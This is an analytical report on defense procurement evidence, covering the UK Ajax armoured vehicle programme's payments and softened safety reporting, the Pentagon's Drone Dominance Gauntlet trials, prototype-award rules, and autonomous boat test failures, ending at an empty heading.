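General Dynamics Land Systems UK, the British arm of an American defense company, won a contract to design and demonstrate the vehicle in 2010. In 2014, while still designing it, the company won a second contract to manufacture 589 vehicles in six versions. This second contract set a firm price of £5.522 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022), an audit for Parliament.

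The Ministry of Defence paid General Dynamics mainly as the company reached production milestones. By December 2021 it had paid £3.167 billion, or 57 percent of the price. General Dynamics had built 324 hulls, 55 percent of the order, and had assembled 143 vehicles and put them through factory acceptance testing. The Army had received 26, about 4 percent of the order. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that none of these was deployable, according to UK Defence Journal's *Ajax delay national security risk say committee*. Some of the money had paid for design work, which has to come before deliveries, and the committee did not find the heavy early spending surprising in itself.

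Production was well under way before the design had been shown to work. The ministry had expected design and manufacture to overlap by three years and four months, but they overlapped by seven years and nine months. In the spring of 2020 the program office calculated that 93 percent of the budget for demonstrating the vehicle had been spent, although the ministry had accepted only 19 percent of the requirements. General Dynamics disputed the office's criticisms and told the auditors that the ministry had not fully defined its acceptance criteria and kept changing them. The auditors blamed both sides for misjudging the work, which involved about 1,200 requirements for each version.

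The ministry told the auditors that the contract had encouraged General Dynamics to put production milestones ahead of quality and performance. The ministry was in a dispute with the company at the time, so it had an interest in blaming the incentives. But *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023) also named incentives that favored manufacture over checking the design as a likely cause of the later trouble. Clive Sheldon, a senior barrister, wrote the review at the defense secretary's request and had no mandate to examine the original purchase.

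### Payments the ministry could have withheld

The two sides reset the contract in 2018 and 2019 and labeled some milestones critical. If General Dynamics was more than two quarters late with one of these, it lost the right to claim payment for any milestone it completed that quarter. It could still ask for part payment, which the ministry's purchasing agency, Defence Equipment and Support, could grant or refuse.

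The agency decided in December 2019 that it had the right to withhold payment. General Dynamics had failed to complete eight of the 11 critical milestones due that year, and the Army had formally received none of the 27 vehicles it was owed. The program office's commercial lead argued strongly for withholding it. The project manager advised against this because he thought it would slow the work. Senior officials paid about 42 percent of what the company had requested.

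The agency paid 40 to 45 percent each quarter throughout 2020. Its officials told Sheldon they wanted to encourage early delivery and to protect the company and its suppliers during the pandemic. Sheldon agreed that cutting off payment during the first lockdown would have been unthinkable. However, the agency did not clear the payments with the ministry's top civil servant, who said he would have expected to hear about them. The agency was spending the Army's money, and an Army official asked for a breakdown so that the Army could agree to the sums. The agency's head of land equipment replied that he was "not seeking any 'concurrence' from HQ Army."

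The ministry then paid nothing in 2021, and by December General Dynamics had received £1.1 billion less than scheduled. The missed milestones had given the ministry grounds to stop paying a year earlier. In the meantime, tests in October and November 2020 had found that noise under the headsets limited some crews to as little as five minutes in a moving vehicle, and the Army had banned driving. The ministry probably stopped paying when it did because of the ban.

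General Dynamics continued building vehicles without being paid. In March 2023 the ministry released £480 million, about half of what it had held back, according to a minister's statement published by Parallel Parliament (2023). The minister said that future payments would depend on "compliant and deployable" vehicles and on progress in the remaining trials.

### Where the warnings stopped

General Dynamics gave the ministry a spreadsheet for calculating how long a crew could ride before noise or vibration reached the legal limits. Scientists at the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory had questioned the vibration testing since 2014. In January 2020 they warned in a formal letter that the spreadsheet relied on inadequate trial data and might underestimate exposure. The company says this criticism came from a misunderstanding about which data it had collected. General Dynamics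 agreed to fit measuring instruments to the trial vehicles, but the trials began in March 2020 without them.

The company maintained that its own crews had suffered no harm and that noise levels were higher with the Army's headsets, which the ministry supplied. The headset argument had some basis, since the National Audit Office found that the Army had known of problems with the headsets since at least 2019. The company supplied a favorable estimate, which the ministry relied on despite its own scientists' advice, but this does not amount to hiding a test result.

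David King, the Ministry of Defence's director of health and safety, criticized the ministry more harshly in a review it published in December 2021. A December 2018 ministry safety notice had called for design changes to reduce vibration, but nobody acted on it, as a minister acknowledged in a statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2021). Overt Defense's *"Complex Combination" Of Institutional Weaknesses Allowed Ajax-Related Hearing Injuries* (2021) reports that the agency kept using the spreadsheet after a February 2020 warning that relying on the company's unverified data was "unethical."

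The program office held back the most information. The laboratory's regular reports went to that office but not to the Army's senior responsible owner, the person accountable for the whole program. The agency also discouraged the scientists from taking technical concerns directly to the Army's safety team. In August 2020, members of the program office wrote a report describing short-term ear damage after only hours in the vehicle and a crew member who felt that his spine was coming out of his body. The office's team leader did not send the report to his superiors because it was provisional and he was waiting for medical specialists to analyze the measurements. Sheldon thought the team leader had acted in good faith but made the wrong decision.

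The Army's own warnings became milder as they moved up the chain of command. In December 2019 the lieutenant colonel in charge of the trials unit wrote that the Army could not take "a Chernobyl style approach of known hazard exposure." He repeated the comparison in February, then accepted the program office's assurance that limits on driving would keep his crews safe. He complained to several officers and officials but did not use the formal safety procedure to pass the risk to the general above him until June 2021. An officer who ranked between them mentioned to the general that crews were getting "tingly feet," which wore off within an hour. That officer assumed the lieutenant colonel would raise anything serious himself, while the lieutenant colonel assumed the officer was passing on his concerns.

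Safety staff also tried to go around the chain of command by taking their evidence to a regulator inside the ministry, which issued a report in May 2020 calling for an immediate halt. The regulator's acting head withdrew the report within a day, saying that it lacked evidence and had not gone through quality control. Sheldon found that he had acted honestly, although the program's political sensitivity had made senior safety officials cautious. The Army's senior responsible owner probably never read the report.

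By June 2021 the lieutenant colonel had counted 167 incidents of pain, harm or injury in a year of trials, and the Army stopped all use of the vehicle. That December, 17 people who had worked on Ajax were still under specialist care for their hearing, according to the UK Defence Journal. Doctors had recommended long-term limits on noise exposure for 11 people, seven of whom had hearing problems before they worked on the vehicle.

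### What ministers heard

Officials also softened reports about the schedule. In September 2019 the Army's program director estimated a 10 percent chance of reaching initial operating capability, the point at which the Army could first usefully deploy Ajax, by the July 2020 target. The senior responsible owner proposed telling headquarters that the program "will not" deliver some of the vehicles in time. The purchasing agency's director of land equipment told him that this was the wrong verb and suggested "still achievable." The next quarterly report used the milder wording, which Sheldon noted was, strictly speaking, true of a target with a 10 percent chance of being met.

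Similar gaps appeared over the next year and a half:

| Date | View inside the program | Report to headquarters or ministers |
|---|---|---|
| September to October 2019 | 10% chance of meeting the July 2020 date | "Challenging but remains achievable" |
| May 2020 | A "litany" of technical problems and no reliable schedule | On course for full capability by 2025 |
| September 2020 | Crews reporting injuries, and early measurements above legal action levels in the worst cases | "A breakthrough in unlocking technical and safety issues" |
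| January to February 2021 | Nobody outside General Dynamics believed in the 2025 date | June 2021 date for initial capability rated green, 2025 date rated amber/green |

In October 2020 senior officials told a parliamentary committee that the Army was about to receive the fleet. Sheldon found that no individual statement was incorrect but that the overall impression was too positive. The buyer reported selectively, but Sheldon found no misconduct, didn't think anyone intended to mislead, and attributed much of it to optimism. Ministers first heard about the noise problem in November 2020.

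General Dynamics had some influence over what senior officials saw. The agency's head of land equipment required the company and the program office to agree on the slides before each high-level review. Members of the program office told Sheldon that the slides did not reflect their views. The head of land equipment disagreed and said he had asked at every meeting whether anyone objected.

### Declared ready in 2025

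Most of these findings were public by 2023, and the ministry had promised to act on them. That November, it said it had completed half of Sheldon's 24 recommendations and given officials more ways to raise safety concerns (Markson, 2023, *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review*). The defense secretary had already announced that the program had "turned a corner," and the Ministry of Defence repeated the claim in its *Ministerial statement on Ajax Lessons Learned Review*.

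In November 2025 the ministry declared that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, more than five years after the original date. Later that month soldiers fell ill during an exercise called Titan Storm. *'Angry is an understatement'* (Markson, 2026) says 35 soldiers reported noise and vibration symptoms, while the Public Accounts Committee counted 33. The defense minister Luke Pollard paused training with the vehicle and in December also halted trials.

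In January 2026 Pollard withdrew the declaration. The ministry also removed the senior responsible owner after a review found that officials had not raised safety issues at a high enough level. Pollard said briefings to ministers "did not reflect the full breadth" of the risks. Sheldon had described much the same failure in 2020, when different people held several of the main posts.

An independent expert panel had finished its work by May (Parallel Parliament, *Ajax Vehicles*, 2026). In June, Pollard set out a plan that would begin with trials of a few vehicles under strict controls (Lrytas, *Dešimtmetį trunkančios bėdos*, 2026). According to the UK Defence Journal, the Public Accounts Committee said the ministry was placing "unrealistic expectations" on soldiers to operate the vehicle safely while the underlying problems remained.

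On November 30, 2026, the ministry published a review led by Jonathan Simcock, a mechanical engineer. He concluded that the ministry had declared Ajax ready too early and that there had been serious failures in quality, safety and listening to soldiers. According to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026), he found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers, and instead cited optimism bias and poor communication.

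The same day, the ministry approved another £2.2 billion, bringing the total cost to £8.5 billion, according to *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* (Lynch, 2026). Most of the new money is for maintaining and operating the vehicles, although *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) presents it as the price of repairs. Some will pay for modifications, including an automatic track tensioner, if they succeed in trials. The auditors had warned in 2022 that the firm price might not protect the ministry from further spending.

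Limited training has resumed. Pollard says that what happens next will depend on evidence, and General Dynamics now reports to his office on quality every 30 days. The minister therefore gets information from the factory more directly, but the company is still reporting on its own work.

### The company's money and the Army's deadline

The payment terms probably harmed the vehicle more than the reporting. They rewarded General Dynamics for building hulls before the design was final, which left the ministry with hundreds that might need expensive changes.

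Milestone payments explain less about what the ministry's own staff reported. During 2020 General Dynamics received part payments even though it had missed critical milestones, so it lost less money by reporting bad news than the contract terms suggested. In January 2021, after payments had stopped, the ministry still rated the June date green in its quarterly report. By 2025 the payments were supposed to depend on deployable vehicles, but the ministry still declared Ajax ready too early.

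The Army had its own reasons to want good news. It treated the July 2020 date as "immovable" and, as it approached, reduced the number of vehicles required and the capabilities they needed. The government was also preparing a major review of defense and foreign policy, in which the Army was competing with the other services for money. A senior Army officer told Sheldon that getting the vehicle to soldiers would show that Ajax was "not just a concept." In 2019 the program director recommended giving informal notice of the delay because formal notice would bring "adverse publicity at a sensitive time." Sheldon concluded that this sensitivity contributed to the optimistic reports, although he found no active suppression of bad news.

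The agency's leaders also pushed for earlier dates. In 2020 the program office's staff produced a schedule they considered realistic, with vehicles ready for initial operating capability in December 2021. Senior officials challenged them to move the date up to March. After more work they settled on June, with a 50 percent chance of success, but the Army missed that date too.

The buyer's need to show progress seems to be the better explanation for why warnings went no further. Paying early for hulls added to that need by making it harder for the buyer to admit that the vehicle had a problem. Officials told Sheldon that the billions already spent were one source of the "massive pressure" to keep going, and the ministry had spent much of that money on production milestones.

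The evidence is also one-sided. Sheldon formally interviewed more than 40 people from the ministry, its agencies and the Army, but his remit excluded judging General Dynamics and he saw none of its internal documents. The company's lawyers said it would be inappropriate for its vice president to discuss the contract during the dispute. If General Dynamics' engineers had also softened their reports to protect a milestone payment, Sheldon would probably not have found out.

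## Attack drones ordered by rank in government trials, 2026

Companies in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program have less control over the evidence about their products than General Dynamics had over the evidence about Ajax. They bring small attack drones to a military base, where soldiers and Marines fly them in a trial called a Gauntlet. Officials then rank the companies and tie orders unusually closely to the results, ordering the most drones from those at the top and none from those at the bottom.

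The drones are one-way weapons that destroy themselves when they hit a target. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. According to the Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, the program has $1.1 billion to spend over two years and aims to field more than 200,000 drones by 2027. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, runs the program with the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees test ranges.

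### How rank becomes an order

The government announces its prices and quantities before each trial. Under the official notice for the first phase, which BidNet Direct republished, companies bear the risk of development and manufacturing, and the government pays a fixed price "only for units that are delivered and determined acceptable."

The second phase had more elaborate rules, which appear in *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026) from S2MARTS, a channel for Pentagon prototype agreements. Companies could enter a long-range mission against targets 5 to 20 kilometers away, a close-quarters mission of under 2 kilometers, including inside buildings, or both.

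Companies first filed an application declaring that their drones met the minimum requirements. In June, they flew in a qualifier with their own pilots and at their own expense. Long-range drones had to fly at least 10 kilometers, and close-quarters drones had to enter a building through a window and reach the next room despite radio interference like that in a city.

Each company that did well received a paid order for 120 drones. If it did not deliver all of them at least two weeks before the Gauntlet, it lost the payment and its place in the trial. Only military pilots flew in the Gauntlet itself, after the companies had trained them for about three days. Officials combined mission results with the pilots' opinions, the origin of the parts and the company's capacity to mass-produce drones.

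The planned order in each mission was 8,000 drones for first place, falling by 1,000 per place to 4,000 for fifth. A long-range drone sold for $4,500, and at least 60 percent of the drones had to come with a munition or training payload at $3,250 each. First place in the long-range mission was therefore worth about $51.6 million and fifth place about $25.8 million, while sixth place carried no order.

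Ranking fixes one weakness of a pass mark, because a company with a good drone can still gain by making it better than a rival's. But moving from sixth place to fifth is worth four times as much as moving up any other single place, however close the two scores are.

The rules did little to keep weak drones out of the qualifier. Each entrant had to use up at least 20 drones, which would cost about $90,000 at the long-range order price. If a company makes a 10 percent profit on a fifth-place order, a 3.5 percent chance of winning one is enough to recover that sum on average. Travel and staff raise the real cost, but 49 companies still brought 79 different drones.

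### Gauntlet 1

The first Gauntlet ran from February to early March 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia. Travis Metz, who leads the program, described the trials in Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. Pilots made about 800 individual flights over two weeks. They flew drones 10 kilometers to a net, attacked urban targets by day and night, and in one task steered a drone one room deep into a building. Some companies also took part in live-fire tests.

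Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that the pilots had only two hours of training on each drone and that the targets stood still. After each mission, the pilots answered questions, including whether they would take the drone into battle. Metz said the answers to that question correlated with all the other data.

Eleven companies made the leaderboard. Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, came first with 99.3 points out of 100. Neros, a California startup, came second with 87.5. The last six companies scored between 70 and 72.9.

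Order sizes followed rank, so they had little to do with the gaps between scores. Skycutter's lead of nearly 12 points over Neros earned it at most 100 extra drones. Nokturnal AI, in eighth place, beat Ascent AeroSystems, in tenth, by 0.2 points and got an order for 240 more drones. At the program's average price of about $5,000 per drone, that difference came to about $1.2 million.

Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.2 points. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program* (2026) names 26 entrants, so each drone flew about 31 sorties on average. If a drone succeeds in 60 percent of its missions in the long run, its success rate over 31 flights will typically differ from that by about 9 percentage points. This is only a rough guide to the precision of the Gauntlet score, which included more than successful flights. Metz acknowledged that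 the weather and differences between pilots added noise.

The score alone is also a poor guide to model behavior. General Cherry, a Ukrainian company, ranked seventh in long-distance strike but missed the overall leaderboard. Program officials wrote that a capable drone could score poorly if it was hard to use. They called the leaderboard "a snapshot" of performance in these missions and "not a statement about the best drones in the industry."

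### Gauntlet 2 and the 24 percent

The second Gauntlet took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer. In *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, Harper (2026) reports that pilots flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drone designs from 19 companies. The department now planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

Officials announced that all 11 platforms in the long-range mission had reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24 percent of drones had reached 10 kilometers in Gauntlet 1. This sounds like an enormous improvement in six months, but the two trials differed in several ways:

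| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection before the trial | Written applications | Applications, a flying qualifier and a delivery test |
| Pilots' training | Two hours per drone | About three days |
| Missions | Every drone ranked on both long-range and urban strikes | Companies chose one or both |
| Targets | Fixed | Fixed and moving, as planned |
| Radio conditions | Pine trees weakened the signal | Jamming of radio links and satellite navigation, as planned |

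The qualifier affects the comparison most. It removed any long-range drone that could not fly 10 kilometers, so every platform that reached Fort Carson had in effect already passed the old test. In Gauntlet 1, drones that could not fly that far stayed in the total and lowered the percentage, as did small, agile drones better suited to buildings than to long flights.

The announcement also compared drones in one trial with platforms in the other. If "24 percent of drones" meant 24 percent of flights, both figures could be true without any improvement. Suppose 11 platforms each make 20 independent flights, with a 24 percent chance of covering the distance on each flight. The chance that every platform succeeds at least once is about 96 percent.

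The officials may have been counting designs instead. Six out of 25 is 24 percent, and DroneXL (2026) gives the number of competitors as 25. That would make the comparison fairer, although the second group would still be stronger because of the qualifier. A useful comparison would need the number of attempts and successes at each distance for drones that flew in both trials.

Some of the improvement is probably real, because fifteen kilometers is well beyond the qualifier's minimum and the planned jamming should have made the flights harder. Better-trained pilots would also have improved the results, but that would be little evidence that the drones themselves had improved.

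The ranking changed substantially between the trials. Skycutter fell to fourth in the long-range mission and missed the close-quarters leaderboard. Auterion, Griffon Aerospace, Ascent and Ukrainian Defense Drones won places only in the first round, while Swarm Defense Technologies, XTEND and Vector won places only in the second. These changes support the officials' description of the first ranking as a snapshot, but they don't prove that either ranking was wrong, because the second round had new missions and a stronger field.

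### Delivered, but pending inspection

A Gauntlet ranks companies on the drones they bring to it, but soldiers receive thousands of others built later. The program publishes a tracker of these deliveries. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that as of August 25, companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones listed on the tracker. The 22,320 listed was well below the 30,000 that Metz had said the department had ordered.

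The companies were supposed to have finished by then, but only three of the 11 had. Roblin blames a shortage of parts that meet US rules restricting Chinese components. Neros delivered its 2,400 drones early and received a bonus order for 2,000 more.

Delivery didn't necessarily mean the buyer had accepted the drones. Ukrainian Defense Drones had delivered all 2,000 of its drones, but the tracker listed every one as "pending inspection," along with everything Skycutter and ModalAI had delivered. Roblin suggests that inspectors might have found problems with components, or that the delay might be bureaucratic and beyond the companies' control. Waiting seems to have been normal. Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* gave an earlier count, when the military had accepted 1,040 drones from Neros and none of the 560 that the other companies had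 shipped.

Acceptance testing could show whether a company's two-thousandth drone works like those the soldiers flew in March, but it is unclear how much the inspectors test. The second-phase rules allow the government to reject drones with forbidden parts. DCMA, the Pentagon's contract management agency, describes a separate approval process in which inspectors log every component against a list. Neither the rules nor DCMA's description mentions a test flight before acceptance. Checking where parts came from can't show whether a software update has made the drone worse at following a moving truck.

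Test flights would be cheap by military standards because the drones are expendable. Showing 90 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence takes only 16 flights if none fail. Running that test twice, on drones chosen at random from each half of an 8,000-drone long-range order, would use up $144,000 worth of drones, or 0.4 percent of the cost of the drones in the order.

Officials announced the Gauntlet 2 winners about three weeks after Roblin's count. Skycutter and ModalAI both won places, which brought orders for 5,000 and 4,000 drones under the published schedule. Inspectors may have accepted some of the two companies' earlier drones in the meantime. The rules provided only that late deliveries "may affect" later awards, so a company with a good rank could get a second order before the buyer had accepted any drones from the first.

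Napatree won the third-place order from Gauntlet 1, but by August the tracker listed Perennial Autonomy in Napatree's place and showed no deliveries. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has backed both companies. It is unclear whether Perennial will supply the same drone that earned the ranking.

### What the companies can still influence

The best argument for the Gauntlets is that a company can't raise its score by writing a better report. TRW and General Dynamics, by contrast, both supplied analysis that officials relied on. In a Gauntlet, a company trains a soldier for a few hours or days, then watches that soldier fly its drone. Under the second-phase rules, companies could expect no contact with the pilots during the scenarios. The trial resembles operational testing, although the Pentagon's rules for operational testing are stricter.

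Companies still supply some of the evidence. Their own pilots flew in the second-phase qualifier and in the optional live-fire tests of Gauntlet 1. In the second phase, companies could also request a "demo lane," a block of time to show abilities that the standard tests didn't cover, and officials could take the results into account. These demonstrations are closer to contractor testing because the company chooses what to show.

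Companies had the information they needed to tune their drones to the first trial. In late 2025, DefenseScoop quoted a program document describing the missions they should expect, a 10-kilometer strike over open ground and a 1-kilometer strike in a simulated town, both with a 2-kilogram dummy payload. There is no public evidence that any company tuned its drone so narrowly that it would do worse elsewhere, and the program itself wanted drones designed for long flights with heavy loads. For Gauntlet 2, the organizers withheld the full scenarios and used less predictable missions, the standard defense against tuning to a known test.

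No one has documented a company sending unusually good drones to a trial. Soldiers flew the Gauntlet with drones from the 120-drone order, which makes this harder, but a company could still inspect 120 drones by hand much more carefully than 8,000. The rules also provide for design changes after the trial by requiring companies to update their training materials when a change affects how soldiers operate or maintain the drone.

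Jamming can defeat attack drones. During a 2025 DIU trial of longer-range drones in Alaska, one drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill, according to UAS Vision's *Jammed and Confused*. Another flew past its target and burst into flames when it hit the ground. Trent Emeneker, the DIU official in charge, told reporters that the result was not what he had hoped for. Readers who see only an overall ranking could miss this kind of failure, though these flights were not part of the Gauntlet.

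Gauntlet 1 tested drones against weak radio signals only by accident, when pine trees weakened the signals. Jamming was supposed to be central to Gauntlet 2, but Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports that Leo Burkardt, the Army officer who briefed industry on the test plans, said limits on radio emissions at test ranges made realistic jamming difficult. Officials did not say how strong the jamming was when the 11 platforms reached 15 kilometers. They also did not publish results for rain or high wind, although the rules called for drones that work in all weather.

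A company that knows its drone fails in such conditions has little reason to say so, and the published rules don't require a list of known failures. This makes selective reporting easy, but no case of it has been documented in the program. The government also keeps much of the evidence private. Under the second-phase rules, officials would not share the scoring method or debrief losing companies, and the Navy had to approve any press release about the project.

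Keeping the scoring method secret makes it harder for companies to tune their drones to it, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a company won because of its strikes, its controls or its factory. The rules also don't cover what happens when a range fault or a pilot's mistake spoils a flight, so outsiders can't tell whether officials threw out any flights as no-tests, or whose.

### How much of the flying is autonomous

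A drone can win orders with very little autonomy, even though the Department of War describes the drones it wants as "artificial intelligence-enabled." Skycutter's winning drone in Gauntlet 1 could run on a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind it, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). The cable protects the pilot's video and commands from radio jamming, so the drone doesn't need software that can finish the attack alone. Metz said drones on such cables were among the best performers.

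He also said that many successful attacks used some form of automated terminal guidance, software that steers the drone for the last part of the flight after the pilot selects a target on the screen. This is autonomy, but a narrow kind, because a person has already found the target and decided to attack it.

The second-phase rules encouraged, but did not require, automatic target recognition, control of several drones by one person, and software that continues the mission after losing the radio link. Officials expected drones with these features to do better than manually flown ones, so companies had a reason to add them, but the trial rewarded successful missions whether the success came from the pilot or the software.

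This is sensible if the Army only wants to know which drone to buy, but it is much less useful for understanding how the software behaves. A mission may still count as a success if a skilled pilot corrects a drone that has locked onto the wrong vehicle, and a drone whose guidance worked perfectly may lose points because a poor pilot chose the wrong window. A Gauntlet ranking would therefore be weak evidence that a drone could find armored vehicles without a pilot.

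After Gauntlet 2, the winners made the public claims about autonomy. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) quotes Neros as saying its drone can "fly itself to an operator-selected target." Perennial said its drones had delivered "precise, autonomous engagement when it counted." Both statements may be accurate, but neither company said how many sorties used the software or how often it chose or followed the wrong target.

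Answering those questions would require a record, for every flight, of when the software was in control and what it was tracking. The second-phase rules favored, but did not require, drone ground equipment that transmitted video and flight data during the trial.

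## Autonomous boats and combat aircraft bought as prototypes

The Gauntlets used a published schedule to convert a company's rank into an order. Under an ordinary prototype agreement, an official instead decides in writing whether a company has "successfully completed" its prototype project. If it has, the government may order production models from that company without a new competition. Outsiders can check very little of that decision when the prototype is a self-steering boat or aircraft.

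### What "successful completion" means

The rule is in *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* (10 U.S.C. 4022). Subsection (f) requires both a competitive original award and successful completion, but it doesn't define success.

Under a Department of Defense guide (2023), a company succeeds if it meets the project's key technical goals, satisfies the success metrics in the agreement, or achieves "a particularly favorable or unexpected result" that justifies production. The imaginary drone from earlier could find only six of ten vehicles, miss its pass mark, and still qualify if it proved to be an excellent radio relay that an official thought worth producing.

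A government agreements officer negotiates the agreement with the company, and it must state the conditions for success, according to *Prototype Other Transactions*, a reference page from DAU, the Pentagon's school for procurement staff. Under this guidance, officials can mix objective and subjective measures and update them in projects with several phases. They can also declare success before a project ends, so that a finished part can go into production while work continues on the rest. For example, they could declare a boat's navigation successful while its target recognition was still unreliable.

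This flexibility is useful because nobody knows at the start of an experimental project exactly what a good result will look like. The guide describes an Air Force software project in which officials declared success after the team had built and deployed four applications. A tool for scheduling aerial refueling saved about $200,000 a day in fuel. Software that people use every day is better evidence than most staged demonstrations.

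The approving official has to put the finding of success in writing. If the follow-on is a conventional procurement contract, the contracting officer relies on documentation from the agreements officer who handled the prototype and doesn't judge the prototype again, under the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2022). When a commenter on the draft rule asked for clear guidance on what counts as successful completion, the department answered that this belonged in a separate policy.

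For a follow-on award above $100 million, an official must also determine in writing that using this route is essential to critical national security objectives. The director of DIU is one of the officials who can make this determination, and whoever makes it must notify the congressional defense committees. The statute doesn't require an independent tester to agree that the prototype worked for an award of any size.

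On a DIU project, the same organization can choose the company, negotiate the criteria and judge the result. DIU exists to get commercial technology into military use, so it probably also benefits when a prototype succeeds.

The public sees very little of this process. Proposals, business plans and confidential technical information that companies submit while seeking an award are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act for five years. The prototype statute doesn't require the Defense Department to publish its finding on whether a project succeeded. In 2022 the department said it did not collect data on how many follow-on production contracts it awarded each year, so it is hard to work out how often a finding of success leads to production.

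A company could decline to compete for a small prototype project without realizing that the winner might also get the production order, because the original solicitation no longer has to provide for a follow-on contract. The 2022 rule required both the solicitation and the agreement to do so. After Congress changed the law, a revision in the Federal Register (2023) kept the requirement only for the agreement.

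### HII's "critical test"

On August 11, 2026, the shipbuilder HII (2026) announced in a headline that its autonomous Romulus boat had "successfully passed a critical" Pentagon test. In the text below, HII wrote that DIU had recognized the successful completion of a prototype project called PRIME, which sought small, production-ready autonomous boats. HII had won its place in a competition that attracted 116 proposals.

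The boat, called the Watcher, is a version of the Romulus-25, an 8.2-meter interceptor that can carry up to 1,000 pounds. HII's Odyssey software steers it. HII and its partner MetalCraft Marine delivered two Watchers in December 2025 for the US Marine Corps, according to Naval Today's *HII, MetalCraft Marine deliver USV prototypes to US Marine Corps* (2026).

A completion notice covers a whole project, and the release doesn't identify any one test as critical. It lists contractor demonstrations, government-led assessments of the autonomy, evaluations of performance and handling at sea, and testing in degraded environments. At least some of the evidence therefore came from government-led tests, though HII didn't say how much.

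In the passage that HII quoted, DIU wrote that the Watcher had "successfully demonstrated its appropriateness to address the Department of the Navy's operational need" for interceptors. DIU then described what such interceptors do: travel hundreds of miles through contested waters, watch an area for threats, and sprint to intercept a vessel that is maneuvering and won't cooperate. DIU said only that the Watcher had been shown to suit this need, not that it had done all of these things in its trials, though it may have.

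The difference matters because a mission with several stages is harder to complete than any one stage. If a boat succeeds at each of the three stages 90 percent of the time, and the stages are independent, it completes the whole mission only about 73 percent of the time. HII didn't say whether either boat had completed all three stages in a single run.

HII also reported that DIU found it had met the key technical goals and success metrics, which covers two of the guide's three grounds for success. The release doesn't include the goals, the number of attempts, or how often a person had to take over, and it describes no failures. The release is weak evidence of model behavior, even if DIU's decision was sound.

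The name is also confusing because HII is building a much larger Romulus with a range of 2,500 nautical miles. In December 2025 that vessel was 30 percent complete and due for sea trials in late 2026, according to Naval Today's *HII's USV prototype hits 30% completion, on track for 2026 sea trials* (2025). HII (2026) said in June that the Navy had chosen the Romulus to advance to at-sea testing for its medium-sized autonomous vessel program. The August notice contains no information about whether the larger vessel works.

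Apart from the headline, HII's wording was fairly careful, describing only a "potential" move to production. The government had led some of the tests, so officials knew far more than readers of the release. Nothing in the release suggests that HII misled the officials.

### Boats that stopped and boats that collided

Other autonomous boats had failed a year earlier, in May 2025, when the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, autonomy software from the defense startup Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs, automatically idled and drifted near other vessels in the exercise. Military staff worked overnight and were still towing boats to shore at 9 a.m. The Wall Street Journal reported the incident that November, and Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces its account. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military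 Tech Glitches*, which summarizes the Journal's article, says that more than a dozen boats were idled.

Stopping may be the safest response for a boat that receives commands it can't use, but it is less safe when many boats stop at once in water that others are using. The Navy told the Journal that the exercise was handled safely.

Four sailors disagreed in a routine follow-up report. They warned of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations, and contracting performer misguidances," and named Anduril. They wrote that people could die unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration.

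The Journal took "misguidances" to mean that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. The word could cover anything from bad operating instructions to false assurances about the software, and the published excerpt doesn't include what the representatives said. The opinion of four sailors is also not an official finding. Still, it is the closest thing in these trials to a documented complaint that a company gave its customer wrong information.

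Two more accidents followed that summer. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation republished by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, describes a July test off California meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, made the two boats. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes video in which the moving boat approaches at high speed and appears to continue on its course after the collision.

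A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers pulled out the captain, who declined medical attention.

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon did not respond to questions about the cause, and the Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents.

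After the collision, DIU indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels, according to two people familiar with the matter. An L3Harris executive said the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. Reuters did not establish that L3Harris's software had caused either accident. If DIU paused the contract because of the accidents, it was using its power over payment as advocates of outcome-contingent contracts recommend.

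The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. Saronic had received at least $20 million through prototype agreements but had not announced a major contract, so it probably had more to gain than BlackSea from performing well. Neither figure is evidence of what either company told the Navy.

In April 2025 the Navy's main office for buying drone boats also promoted the technology, calling a demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's vessels "a major step forward in advancing maritime autonomy." By August the Pentagon was reviewing that office because of a series of setbacks, four people told Reuters.

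### Anduril's reply

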